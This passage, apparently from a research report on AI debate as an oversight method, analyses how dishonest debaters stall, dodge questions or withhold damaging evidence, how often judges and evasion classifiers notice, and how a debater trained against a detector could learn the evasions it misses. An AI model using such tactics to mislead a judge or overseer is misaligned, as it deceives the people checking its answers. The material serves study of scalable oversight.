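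### Judges who stop too soon

Stalling works only if judges give up easily, and there is some evidence that they do. In 25% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after a single round. In another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after switching to the other answer, so neither debater could respond to the reasoning behind the switch. For consultancies, the figures were 8% and 4%. There were only about two dozen wrong debate verdicts, so the debate percentages represent roughly six cases and two cases. They also leave out judges who stopped equally early and were right.

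Nobody can have stalled for long in a debate that lasted one round, but these cases show how little it takes for a judge to stop. In a debate about a story called "The Avenger", the judge read two opening statements, moved from 50% to 30% on the correct answer, and ended the debate because there was "likely to be no follow up". At 30%, the judge still had 0.88 bits of uncertainty, so another round would have been worthwhile if it had even a 6% chance of settling the question. The judge dismissed the next replies without asking for them, whereas a debater who stalls needs several rounds to get a judge to do that.

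Michael and colleagues suspect that judges were also weighing the time and effort of judging another round, which the scoring rule left out. An extra round cost judges no money, since they earned an hourly wage whatever they scored. But participants could log in and take their turns whenever they liked, so a debate could stretch over days, and the "Cool War" judge apologised for a misreading made "last week". If repeating a question means returning to a half-remembered story days later, the 0.05-bit penalty for another round is a poor measure of the effort involved.

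### Slow replies as a clue

The scoring rule counts rounds but not waiting time, so a debater's slow reply doesn't lower the judge's score. The delay might still be a sign of dishonesty, which is why the platform delivered the speeches in pairs. This safeguard can't work in a consultancy, which has no second speech to wait for.

Hiding the delay made sense because the experiment tested whether *arguments* reveal the truth. If judges had picked the right answer by noticing slow replies, debate would have looked better than it is. Delay would probably have been an unreliable clue, since people who log in at different times reply late for many reasons, and an honest debater may be slow because they are checking the story. Once debaters knew that judges were timing them, a dishonest one could also prepare early, while an honest one might rush.

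### Fixing the length, or adding to it

The simplest defence against stalling is to fix the number of rounds, as Khan and colleagues did with their three-round debates. A debater then can't wear the judge down into stopping early. Human judges reached 88% accuracy in these debates, so a fixed length doesn't have to prevent accurate judgments.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also gave each debater three turns, limited to 100 words each to hold people's attention. Their judges read debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Before reading, 41.3% chose the correct answer, so first impressions favoured the false one, and this is when Kovařík and Carey's stall would benefit a debater. Afterwards 57.6% were correct. Consultancies with the same number of rounds produced no improvement.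 Evidently a short debate can overcome a bad first impression, but these judges couldn't question the debaters, so the study doesn't test the effect of dodging a judge's questions.

When a debate has a fixed number of rounds, though, a judge who is still waiting for an answer after the last round can't ask for another. The debaters also know which turn is last, and can use it to make claims that nobody will have a chance to refute. This is why Michael and colleagues prefer debates without a set limit, where a debater always has to allow for another reply. They suspect that fixed length is one reason debate failed to help judges in earlier experiments with one or two turns, but those judges could also skim the story for themselves, so the experiments aren't closely comparable.

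For early stopping, they propose a compulsory extra round after the first one and after any change of mind, or a bigger reward for judges who are right. An extra round would have given the honest debater in "The Avenger" a chance to answer. But it would also lengthen every debate that the opening statements had already settled, and give a dishonest debater one more chance to talk the judge out of a correct change of mind. A determined staller could still get through the extra round with one more empty reply. The value of more rounds is less clear when the judge is a language model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge, while in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

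A third option is to let the state of the debate determine when it ends. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes a system for groups of language models that are trying to agree, in which a judge model scores how far their positions have converged after each round. The system adds up the evidence from these scores and stops the debate once it points clearly enough to agreement or disagreement, or after a maximum number of rounds. Opposing debaters never agree, so a version for them would have to track the judge's credence instead. A debater could then stall to keep the evidence inconclusive until the maximum, and the debate would again have a fixed length.

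Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, avoid the problem by measuring the judge's work only by how much the judge reads. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a single step that is wrong. The judge reads the pointer and checks that step. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits, however long the transcript is. Padding therefore gains a debater nothing, and silence isn't allowed because the rules require a definite value at every step. A debater answering questions about a story in English doesn't have to give definite values, and the opponent can point to an empty reply but can't make the judge see that it is empty.

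## Whether listeners notice a dodged question

A non-answer can't count against a debater unless the judge notices it. The judges of "Cosmic Yo-Yo" and "Lex" noticed, but transcripts can't show how often judges miss a non-answer. An experimenter can measure this by scripting the dodge and then asking the audience what they heard.

### Answering a similar question

Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, used a mock political debate to test whether listeners notice a dodged question. The first speaker was asked about education and answered the question. The second speaker always gave the same answer about the rising cost of health care, beginning "I am glad you asked me about this". Some participants heard him asked about health care, while others heard him asked about the illegal drug problem, which his answer never mentioned. Participants then had to pick his question from a list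 of four topics.

In the first of four studies, Rogers and Norton showed 333 people a four-minute video online. Some saw a speaker answer the question asked, while others saw the speaker dodge a question about drugs by talking about health care. Among viewers told only to pay attention, 88% of those who saw the matching answer picked the right question afterward, compared with 39% of those who saw the dodge. Among viewers told to think about whether they liked the speakers, the figures were 78% for the matching answer and 25% for the dodge. A third group was told to watch for whether the speakers answered their questions, and 69% of those who saw the dodge remembered the drug question. Across all three groups, 40% of the people who saw the dodge thought the question had been about health care.

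Rogers and Norton explain this by limited attention. People who meet a stranger automatically judge whether they like and trust him, and they assume that what he says is relevant, which leaves little attention for comparing the answer with the question. The evidence that listeners judge the person by default is fairly weak, because it rests on finding no significant difference between the first two groups, which had only about fifty people each in the dodge condition. Rogers and Norton say the explanation needs further testing. The evidence that telling people what to watch for helps is much clearer.

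The second study measured how dodging a question affects listeners' opinion of the speaker. 243 people heard an audio version and rated him from 1 to 6 on trust, liking, honesty and ability. He averaged 3.46 after the health-care question and 3.28 after the drug question, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Other participants heard a question about the War on Terror, to which the same answer was absurd. They rated him 2.75 on average, and 70% of them remembered the question, compared with 54% for the drug question.

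Participants who remembered the War on Terror question rated the speaker much lower than those who didn't (a correlation of −0.49). With the drug question, remembering made almost no difference (0.08). About half of that group remembered the question and still didn't hold the answer against him. Some may have thought health care was a fair answer, since addiction is a medical problem, and others may have noticed the dodge without thinking worse of him.

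In the third study, with 275 people, the speaker answered the health-care question in the same words but with pauses and "um"s. He averaged 2.78, well below the 3.24 he got for fluently answering the wrong question. An honest debater who struggles to explain a true answer could suffer in the same way, though a written answer would at least not have the "um"s.

The fourth study tested a remedy that some broadcasters use, which is to keep the question on the screen during the answer. Among 288 online viewers, 39% of those who saw the dodge without the text remembered the drug question, compared with 88% of those who saw it with the text. The text had disappeared by the time of the memory test, so participants had to recall the question.

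Remembering the question is only a rough measure of noticing a dodge, however. A listener who has forgotten the question can work it out from an answer that addresses it, but will infer the wrong question from a dodge. The gap between 88% and 39% may therefore mean that many people forgot the question in both cases and the dodge only revealed this, though the speaker escapes notice either way. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the share who remembered the drug question without help ranged from 39% to 67% across the four studies.

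### From a video to a transcript

None of the four studies used a written exchange. Rogers and Norton showed the health-care answer to 48 readers, and 94% of them picked out the question it fitted. But those readers had not seen the drug question, so this shows only that the answer was clear, not that people reading a debate would have noticed the dodge.

A judge in a story debate is better placed to notice a dodge than somebody watching television, because the judge wrote the question, wants the answer and can scroll back to compare the two. This is closest to the experimental condition with the question on screen, so judges should seldom completely forget their own questions. They are more likely to lose track of a question that one debater put to the other, especially in a static debate, where they read the whole exchange at once. Rereading also takes time and attention. The judges in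 the OpenAI physics debates had trouble tracking which objections the debaters had answered, even though they could look back.

The mechanism Rogers and Norton propose should be weaker in writing, where readers have no face or voice to like. It may not disappear, since the judge who complained about a debater's emojis was evidently still reacting to the person.

Rereading helps less when the judge doesn't know the subject. Every viewer knew that illegal drugs and health insurance are different topics. But suppose the judge asks whether Mara read the pressure gauge, and the debater replies that she checked the console. That may be an answer if the gauge is on the console, but it is a dodge if the gauge is across the room. A judge who hasn't read the story can't tell which by comparing the two sentences, while the opponent knows immediately.

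Rogers and Norton also warn that broadcasters often caption an answer with a vague summary such as "the economy", which could make dodging easier. A judge who remembers only having asked "something about the gauge" may miss a dodge for the same reason. Showing the judge's exact question above each reply would be a simple precaution.

### Accusations of dodging

A judge who misses a dodge may still hear about it from the opponent. Intagliata's *Candidates Tend to Not Dodge Questions* reports that David Clementson, a communication researcher, examined the transcripts of 14 US presidential debates and found 51 accusations of dodging. About two thirds of the accusations had no merit because the accused candidate had stayed on topic.

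Staying on topic is an easy test to pass, and the dishonest debater in "Cosmic Yo-Yo" passed it without giving the evidence the judge wanted. If a reply has to supply the information requested, as in Bull's studies of interviews, more of the candidates' accusations might be fair. But an accusation from someone trying to win is poor evidence until the judge has compared the question with the reply.

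Listeners may believe an accusation of dodging without checking it. Clementson (2018), in *Effects of Dodging Questions*, draws on truth-default theory, in which people presume that others are honest until something makes them suspicious. Clementson and Xie (2020), in *Effects of partisan bias on perceptions of evasion*, explain that a reporter's challenge can make people suspicious, but the theory also predicts that they presume honesty especially strongly in members of their own group. In Ohio State University's *No, presidential candidates don’t usually dodge tough questions*, Clementson suggests that this is why so many Americans think candidates constantly dodge, since they hear the candidates they support accuse the others and believe them. The count of accusations can't test this explanation, because it involved no listeners.

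Clementson also ran experiments with viewers, one of which Fradera (2017) describes in *Politicians*. An actor played a politician with no obvious party, and participants believed he was a real politician. In some versions he answered all of a reporter's questions, and in others he dodged one, for instance by switching topics. Viewers tended to judge the evasive politician more harshly. This is compatible with Rogers and Norton's results if the change of topic was conspicuous, such as answering a question about terrorism by talking about health care.

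Allegiance also affects how viewers see the questioner. According to Grady College's *5 ways politicians benefit from really hostile media interviews*, Democrats found Fox News more hostile than Republicans did, and the reverse was true of CNN, whether or not the interviewer was civil. In an experiment with a liberal Democrat on Fox News, viewers from both parties who found the interviewer more hostile also trusted the politician more.

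Judges in the story debates have no party to support, and nearly all of them start close to 50%. After a round or two they usually lean towards one debater, and might then read that debater's vague replies more charitably. This is a guess based on the political studies, which didn't test it. Those studies do suggest that an opponent should expose a dodge by quoting the question and the reply, since an angry accusation may win sympathy for the debater who dodged. A false accusation can also hurt the accused debater even when the judge rejects it, because answering it may use up part of a 750-character turn.

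### Nine kinds of reply

Several groups have tried to get software to recognise dodged questions. Thomas and colleagues based their 2026 competition on categories they published in 2024, which sort replies by how clearly they answer a question, regardless of what the speaker intended. There are three broad classes and nine types. Each type belongs to exactly one class (*ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, 2026). The definitions below follow *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, and the invented examples are all replies to the question of whether Mara read the pressure gauge before shutting off the pump.

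| Class | Type | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear reply | Explicit | States the information in the form requested | Yes, she read it first. |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Gives the information without stating it | She already knew the needle stood at nine. |
| Ambivalent | General | Is too general for the question | She was careful with instruments. |
| Ambivalent | Partial | Gives only one part of the information | She read it at some point that day. |
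| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question | The company treated its engineers badly. |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Starts on topic, then makes a different point | The gauge matters less than what the shutdown cost. |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | Refuses to answer | I won't speculate about that. |
| Clear non-reply | Claiming ignorance | Says the speaker doesn't know | I don't know whether she did. |
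| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks what the question means | Which gauge? |

The training data come from 287 interviews with four US presidents between 2006 and 2023. Thomas and colleagues used ChatGPT to split multi-part questions, which gave 3,445 question-and-reply pairs. Three trained annotators checked and labelled the pairs, and all three labelled the same 317 so that the researchers could measure agreement. Overall kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.64 for the three classes and 0.48 for the nine types.

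Teams then classified 237 new pairs, and Thomas and colleagues scored their systems by *macro-F1*. The F1 score for a category combines the share of the system's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages the categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The best system scored 0.89 on the three classes and 0.68 on the nine types. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports a median score of 0.72 on the three classes, and the median on the nine types was about 0.52. The scoring was generous, since two people labelled each pair and a system got credit for matching either of them.

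The 0.89 score is less useful to a debate judge than it looks, because the ambivalent class includes both replies that ignore the question and replies that answer it indirectly. A system could get a perfect score without telling the two apart. The clear non-replies also include an honest "I don't know". A judge who wants to know whether the debater supplied the information needs the replies sorted into the nine types, and on that task the best score was no higher than the organisers' baseline.

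### Which evasions pass for answers

Annotators almost never confused clear replies with clear non-replies (kappa was 0.97), but when one of the two classes was ambivalent, kappa fell to between 0.65 and 0.71. Among the nine types, general replies were particularly hard to tell from implicit answers (kappa was 0.43) and deflections (0.56). For example, one reader takes "She was careful with instruments" to mean that Mara checked the gauge, another finds it too vague to settle the question, and a third thinks the debater has changed the subject to Mara's character.

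Software has trouble with the same types, and also with some that seem easy. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) lists twelve clear non-replies that its system classified as ambivalent. In one, a president said he wouldn't go into a question because the questioner was interested in assigning blame. The system may have treated the remark about blame as part of an answer. In another, from 1953, a reporter said, "Mr. President, there is one question that is left unanswered", and the president replied, "What's that?" This is labeled a non-reply, and the paper's analysis treats it as a deflection, but the reporter hadn't asked anything yet, so a cooperative person would also have asked what the question was.

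In *EvasionBench*, Ma, Lin and Yang (2026) studied company executives' answers to financial analysts. They first tried five levels of evasiveness but switched to three (direct, intermediate and fully evasive) because annotators agreed too little. Two people then gave the same label to 89 of 100 replies (kappa 0.835), and ten of the eleven disagreements involved the intermediate level. The best system reached a macro-F1 of 84.9%, and 92.4% on fully evasive replies alone. Its macro-F1 is well above the best score for sorting presidential replies into nine types (0.68), but slightly below the best score for sorting them into three classes (0.89).

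In Ma and colleagues' study, 52% of the best system's errors were direct answers that it classified as intermediate, often because the executive had hedged. When one executive was asked whether something was still expected to occur and replied, "We do expect it to occur soon", the system treated the vague timing as evasion. The system also tended to call an answer direct when an analyst had asked for a number and the executive described specific actions, while annotators marked such answers intermediate because the number was missing. In a debate, these errors would penalize an honest debater who says "probably" and favor one who answers a nearby question in detail.

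### Noticing evasion in court

Courtroom cross-examination resembles debate more closely than a press interview does, because the questioner wants to expose the witness and other people decide who is right. In *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) collected cross-examinations from the American trials of the West Memphis Three, O. J. Simpson and two Enron executives. A journalist and two linguistics students labelled about 800 turns, marking whether each reply was relevant, clear and believable, and whether it committed the witness to something helpful, harmful or neutral, or to nothing. Andrew Fastow, Enron's former finance chief, committed himself to nothing when he responded to a lawyer's accusation with "Are you asking me?"

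People who agree that a witness has missed the question can still disagree about whom that helps. On a shared set of about 150 turns, agreement was 0.72 for relevance and 0.59 for the type of commitment, but only 0.29 for which side was winning.

Zheng and colleagues then gave the same task to twelve language models. On average the models agreed well with the human labels for relevance (0.80), but hardly at all on the type of commitment (0.14). The relevance figure overstates the models' skill, because most replies in the trials were relevant and a model that marked everything as relevant would usually have been right. The type of commitment is hard to judge. In one example, a prosecutor asked an expert witness how many courts had refused to accept him. The expert said that in one case a court had rejected a line of testimony that would have rested on his. The qualifications softened this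 admission, but it still hurt him. One model alternated between "detrimental" and "beneficial" in its written reasoning, then chose "beneficial" because he was controlling the damage. Models with explicit reasoning were somewhat worse than their counterparts at recognising the harm a reply had done to the witness.

These were fairly small or old models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and much stronger ones have come out since. The low score is therefore weak evidence about what current models can do, but it shows that a system can recognise an irrelevant reply without understanding what the speaker gains or loses by it.

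Recognising a deceiver takes more than noticing a dodged question. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, trained models to find the two secretly evil players in the game Avalon, and also gave them the record of teams, votes and missions. In the games the researchers generated, good players could also deflect or talk vaguely, unless they were highly skilled. A system that only flagged deflection would therefore have accused some honest players. The researchers built this overlap into the games, so it doesn't measure how often honest people deflect.

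### A detector as a judge's aid

A detector could help a judge who is tracking several open questions at once, and *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* gives some idea of how reliable it would be. On 308 question-and-reply pairs from the development set, the third-placed system found 91% of the clear non-replies, and it was right 81% of the time when it applied that label. It was less reliable at recognising clear answers, and was wrong 28% of the time when it labelled a reply as one.

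An automated detector's flags are less reliable when evasion is rare. The test set in *EvasionBench* has equal numbers of direct, intermediate and evasive replies, but Ma and colleagues cite a finding that only about 11% of analysts' questions get non-answers. If a detector finds 92% of the evasive replies in the balanced set, and 92% of its flags are right, it wrongly flags about 4% of the other replies. With the same error rates and 11% evasive replies, about a quarter of its flags would be wrong. If a judge used such a tool in debates, the share of wrong flags would likewise depend on how often debaters give non-answers.

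A debater trained against a judge with a detector would also learn to favour whichever non-answers the detector missed, probably general replies and detailed answers to nearby questions. The presidents and executives in the training data weren't trying to fool a classifier. Moving to new material takes work even without an adversary. For *PolERo* (2026), which applies the nine types to Romanian political replies, a linguist had to adapt the definitions and settle borderline cases. Hedging would still cause false alarms. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a third of the simulated evasive witnesses who finally answered a direct demand were still hedging or quibbling.

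The detector would help most in a consultancy, where there is no opponent to point out dodged questions. Even there, a detector given only the transcript can't determine whether checking the console counts as reading the gauge. If it were given the story too, the judge would have another expert to trust.

Thomas and colleagues warn against using a detector's output as evidence on its own. A judge shown only a score such as "80% evasive" couldn't check it and might read it as a probability of lying. It would be safer to show the exact question beside the reply and say what is missing, for example "gives the owner's profession, but not who ran the factory". The judge could check that by rereading two sentences, then ask again.

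## What a non-answer tells a judge about honesty

Suppose a judge notices that a reply misses the question, asks again, and still gets no answer. The judge is right to think worse of that debater's case if dishonest debaters leave questions unanswered more often than honest ones do. The larger this difference, the more the judge's opinion should drop, and the difference varies a great deal from question to question.

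### The likelihood ratio

Let d be the chance that a dishonest debater leaves a given question unanswered, and h the chance that an honest one does. The *likelihood ratio*, d/h, is how many times more probable the non-answer is from a dishonest debater than from an honest one. In a consultancy, the judge starts with even odds on whether the consultant is dishonest. After a non-answer, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) gives

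P(dishonest | non-answer) = d / (d + h)

If d = 0.4 and h = 0.2, the chance that the consultant is dishonest rises from 50% to 0.4/0.6, or 67%. These values of d and h are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

In a debate, exactly one of the two debaters is dishonest. Suppose the judge puts the same question to both and only B answers. Either A is dishonest and dodged while an honest B answered, which has probability d(1 − h), or A is honest and failed to answer while a dishonest B managed to, which has probability h(1 − d). From even odds, then,

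P(A dishonest | only B answers) = d(1 − h) / [d(1 − h) + h(1 − d)]

With the same numbers, this is 0.32/0.44, or 73%. If neither debater answers, the probability of that outcome is d × h whichever of them is dishonest, so the judge stays at 50%.

To interpret a non-answer, a judge needs to know how often honest debaters dodge questions as well as how often dishonest ones do. Suppose a judge starts out 50% sure that a consultant is dishonest. If dishonest consultants left 90% of questions unanswered and honest ones 60%, a non-answer would raise that to only 60%. If the rates were 10% and 1%, it would raise it to 91%. The effect also depends on what the judge already believes. At the 90% and 60% rates, a judge who is 90% sure that a consultant is honest should fall only to 86% after a non-answer.

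It's seldom worth asking a question only to see whether the debater dodges it. A judge at even odds who ignored the content of the answer would learn 0.035 bits on average by questioning a consultant, less than the 0.05-bit penalty for a round in the story debates. Questioning both debaters would yield 0.068 bits, so it would just about be worth doing.

The 73% figure assumes that once the roles are fixed, one debater's failure to answer has no connection with the other's. This is unlikely, because some questions can't be answered by either debater. Suppose the story doesn't contain the answer to 20% of questions, honest debaters answer all the rest, and dishonest debaters dodge a quarter of the rest. The overall non-answer rates are still 0.2 for honest debaters and 0.4 for dishonest ones, and a consultant's non-answer still leaves the judge 67% sure that the consultant is dishonest. But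 in a debate, if B answers a question that A doesn't, the story must contain the answer, so A is dodging and the judge can be certain that A is dishonest.

That certainty depends on B's answer being genuine. If B invents an answer to a question the story doesn't settle, an honest A who says "the text does not say" will look like the one dodging. The judge should ask B for a certified quote before giving A's non-answer much weight.

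A judge also shouldn't double the odds that a debater is dishonest each time the debater fails to answer the same question. Five doublings would raise the probability from 50% to 97%, but the reason for the first non-answer, whether a damaging passage or a gap in the story, is probably also the reason for the fifth. Non-answers to several unrelated questions are better evidence of dishonesty.

### If silence counts against a debater

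So far, d and h have been fixed, but debaters who know that judges hold non-answers against them will give fewer. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied where this kind of incentive leads when sellers can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. Sensible buyers should then assume that whatever a seller withholds is unfavourable.

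Certified quotes put debaters in a similar position, since they can leave a passage out but can't forge one. Suppose the judge asks for a particular passage. Depending on what it contains, quoting it would leave the judge's credence in that debater's answer at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, all equally likely. If no debater ever quoted the passage, the judge would learn nothing from silence and stay at the average, 50%. A debater with a 70% or 90% passage would therefore rather quote it. Silence now comes only from the other three cases, which average 30%, so a debater with the 50% passage quotes it as well. That lowers the average for silence to 20%, so a debater with the 30% passage also quotes it. Only a debater with the 10% passage still has no reason to quote, so a judge who gets no quotation should lower their credence to 10%. Economists call this *unravelling*.

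Debaters with a damaging passage can gain by staying silent if the judge knows they may have nothing to quote, as the accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose that half the time the story contains no relevant passage, and the debater has no way to prove this. Debaters whose passage would leave the judge at 10% or 30% can then keep quiet and pass for debaters who have none. Silence should leave the judge at 41%, because about 71% of the silent debaters have nothing to quote. If the passage exists nine times out of ten, silence should leave the judge at 24%.

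A judge can therefore make silence more informative by asking for something that must exist. The judge in "Muck Man" did this by requesting all the text between two numbered positions. A question like "Is there any evidence about her motives?" works less well, because the true answer might be no.

Unravelling also depends on debaters being unable to lie. They can't lie inside a certified quote, but most of a turn is ordinary prose, where a debater under pressure to answer can make something up.

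### What the right to silence has to do with it

Criminal courts face the same problem when suspects stay silent. Jeremy Bentham thought that an innocent person would nearly always want to speak, which suggests that a right to silence helps only the guilty. *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* (Seidmann and Stein, 2000) argues that guilty suspects can also lie, rather than stay silent or confess. If juries could hold silence against them, more guilty suspects would invent a story when they thought the police were unlikely to disprove it. Knowing this, juries would put less trust in any story without supporting evidence, which would hurt innocent people who couldn't prove where they had been.

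Seidmann and Stein compare the guilty suspect's position to *zugzwang*, in which a chess player must move and every move makes things worse. The suspect doesn't know what evidence the police have, so a lie may work, or it may contradict a witness the suspect has never heard of and become further evidence of guilt. The right to silence in effect lets the suspect pass rather than risk the lie.

To see how this helps the innocent, suppose the police question 50 guilty and 50 innocent suspects. None of the suspects can back up their stories, but the police can disprove half of the false ones. If every guilty suspect lies, 25 false stories remain alongside the 50 true ones, so two-thirds of the remaining stories are true. If 40 of the guilty suspects stay silent instead, only five false stories remain, and 91% of the remaining stories are true.

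It is less certain how well this describes real suspects. Seidmann (2005), in *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, reports that the best data are inconsistent with competing models of interrogation but consistent with this one, which is encouraging but doesn't confirm it. Bibas, a law professor and former prosecutor, objects that the theory is too neat to fit the facts, and notes that only about 10% to 21% of suspects invoke the right, according to figures Seidmann and Stein cite. If most guilty suspects talk anyway, the right can't do much to distinguish them from the innocent. In a later model by Leshem, silence can be the safer choice for innocent suspects too. If many of them choose it, h rises and silence becomes weaker evidence of guilt.

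A debate judge has no reason to ignore non-answers altogether, as the legal rule would require. Seidmann and Stein's argument for the right to silence depends on the criminal standard of proof, and they think this justifies confining the right to criminal cases. A silent defendant goes free unless the prosecution proves its case beyond reasonable doubt. In a debate, neither answer is favored at the start, so a debater who says nothing should expect to lose to one who produces evidence.

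The warning about lies does carry over. If a judge penalizes a non-answer as heavily as an exposed lie, a dishonest debater might as well lie and hope not to be caught. The danger is greatest in a consultancy, where a judge who harshly penalizes "I don't know" may get more confident inventions instead.

Judges of debates about stories treated lies as worse than non-answers. Michael and colleagues found that judges usually voted strongly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, without being told to. This led an honest debater to lose a debate about "Stalemate in Space". The question was whether an official named Perat manipulated a woman named Evelyn by probing her true consciousness, or trusted her because she had fooled him. The second answer was correct, and the judge was 75% confident in it when they asked for evidence about Evelyn's "true" consciousness. The dishonest debater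 wrote about a killing and a visa instead, and the judge complained about the omission.

But the honest debater had claimed that another woman, not Evelyn, did the killing, which was apparently a lie. The dishonest debater then quoted passages suggesting that only Evelyn and Perat were on the balcony where it happened. The judge finished 99% confident in the wrong answer. Inventing a detail about a side issue had hurt the honest debater more than not answering the central question had hurt the dishonest one. The honest debater would probably have done better not to mention the killing.

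### Too little suspicion, and too much

Some experiments have found that people react too weakly to silence, and others that they react quite harshly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in a simple game in which a sender can disclose or withhold private information before a receiver acts. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the missing information. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would act, and the amount they withheld closely followed their predictions.

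In the five-passage example, suppose the judge responds to silence by going to 40% when the right figure is 10%. A debater with the 30% passage then does better by hiding it too, so the judge's leniency keeps the unravelling from finishing.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when receivers didn't get repeated feedback. The judges in the story debates saw the correct answer at the end of each debate, so they may have learned to be warier. Michael and colleagues point out that such feedback won't necessarily be available once an AI debate system is in use. Without it, judges would be in conditions closer to those in which Jin and colleagues' receivers were too trusting.

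In seven experiments published in 2016 as *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, John, Barasz and Norton found that people thought badly of those who chose not to reveal personal information, mainly because they trusted them less. In one experiment that Discover describes, people playing employers preferred a job candidate who admitted using drugs to one who hadn't answered the question. The one who hadn't answered might not have used drugs at all, so the employers seem to have penalised the withholding itself.

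These results are compatible, because the experimenters asked people to do different things. Jin and colleagues' receivers had to estimate something hidden, which meant working out why a sender would want to hide it. The employers only had to decide whom they would rather hire. Someone can distrust a person for keeping a secret and still underestimate how bad the secret is. John and colleagues also found that the negative judgments emerged when people had hidden the information by choice, so it matters whether the withholding looks deliberate.

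A debate judge could make either mistake. A debater who ignores the judge's own question leaves a visible gap, much like the blank space on the job application, and the judge may punish it more than the likelihood ratio justifies. It is harder to notice when a debater leaves a damaging sentence out of an opening statement, because the debater hasn't visibly refused anything and the judge has to imagine what might be missing. Debaters may blame the character limit partly because it makes an omission look involuntary.

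The human consultancies suggest that missing evidence is the bigger danger when there is no opponent. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Knowing about the danger didn't always make judges more cautious. In a consultancy about "The Desert and the Stars", the judge had to decide whether the highest position the reader sees a woman hold is servant or farmer. The consultant, arguing for servant, offered to paste in the whole story to prove that no woman farms, then withdrew the offer because the story was too long. The judge wrote that "for all i know key ev could have been left out" but still went to 98%.

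That verdict was correct. The judge of the consultancy on "The Cool War" had the same suspicion, reached only 60% confidence, and was wrong. If the suspicion was worth mentioning, 98% was probably too high regardless of the outcome. The judge who gave 98% could not tell whether the story had no women farmers or the consultant had left them out.

### Five debates picked at random

Michael and colleagues printed five human debates in full, chosen at random rather than to illustrate a point, so the transcripts give some idea of how judges ordinarily handle unanswered questions.

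| Story | What the dishonest debater left open | What the honest debater left open | Final credence in the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Cosmic Yo-Yo" | Evidence that Starre lied and that her grandfather bought the asteroid | Nothing | 99% |
| "The Princess and the Physicist" | Evidence about the royal family | Proof that the maids were Uxen | 99% |
| "Jupiter's Joke" | Evidence of a ransom plan, and a link to the "joke" in the title | Nothing | 10% |
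| "The Five Hells of Orion" | Nothing | Nothing | 99% |
| "Volpla" | Nothing | Nothing | 99% |

The judge of "Cosmic Yo-Yo" drew the inference most clearly, rising from 91% to 99% in the last round. In odds, that is a move from about 10 to 1 to 99 to 1, as if the round had a likelihood ratio of nearly ten. With the illustrative ratio of 2, the judge would have reached only 95%. The honest debater's last speech must account for some of the rise, since it questioned why Starre would lie to two men she had just agreed to work with.

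A ratio of ten isn't unreasonable for this question, though. If the grandfather had bought the asteroid, the debater defending that answer would have had a strong reason to quote the sentence saying so. If he hadn't, there would be no such sentence to quote, so d is close to 1. The ratio is then close to ten if honest debaters fail to find such a sentence one time in ten. They may fail more often, because Michael and colleagues used only questions that readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, and a true answer to such a question won't always have one sentence that proves it.

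The non-answer also came late. The judge was already 85% confident in the right answer after the opening statements, because the honest debater had quoted a line saying that small asteroids belong to whoever is on them. A judge who ignored the non-answer would still have picked correctly.

In "The Princess and the Physicist", both debaters left a question unanswered. The judge had asked the honest side to prove that some maids at an auction were Uxen. The debater who had just taken over that side quoted a line about maids being auctioned in a village, which doesn't show what they were. If the two questions had been equally important, the non-answers should have cancelled out and left the judge's confidence in the honest side at 75%, but it rose to 99%. There was some reason for the rise, because the dishonest debater had failed to give evidence for a central claim. The new debater had also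 argued that the opponent's own evidence put all the Uxen on one planet. But given the judge's complaint about emojis, the verdict is poor evidence that judges infer dishonesty from missing evidence.

The judge of "Jupiter's Joke" did seem to draw the inference at first. When the dishonest debater admitted having no direct evidence of a ransom plan, the judge's credence in that debater's answer fell from 65% to 50%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The admission alone may have had a larger effect, because the honest debater had to admit a mistake in the same round.

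The judge then asked both debaters to connect their arguments to the "joke" in the title. The honest debater replied that the story doesn't really discuss a joke, and suggested that the title refers to the irony of the hero's expectations proving wrong. The dishonest debater described the supposed trick and never mentioned the joke. In the final comments, the judge wrote that neither side had proved anything about a joke, treating a qualified answer the same as no answer. Because the debaters seemed even on that question, the honest debater's earlier mistakes decided the vote.

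The debaters left no question unanswered in the other two debates. In "The Five Hells of Orion", the judge didn't ask any. The judge had to decide whether the two main characters both felt excitement or alarm, and reasoned after one round that a man in a cell wouldn't be excited. In "Volpla", the judge asked the honest debater for more evidence and wanted to hear counter-arguments, and got both.

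Five debates out of 154 are far too few to estimate d and h. The dishonest debater left something open in three of them and the honest debater in one. In two debates, only one side left a question open. It was the dishonest side both times, but that would happen by chance one time in four. The debaters also weren't questioned equally. In "Cosmic Yo-Yo", the judge addressed every question to the dishonest debater, who therefore had more chances to leave one open. Judges tend to question the side they doubt, so even a much larger count would have to allow for how many questions each side received.

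### Refusing to affirm a claim

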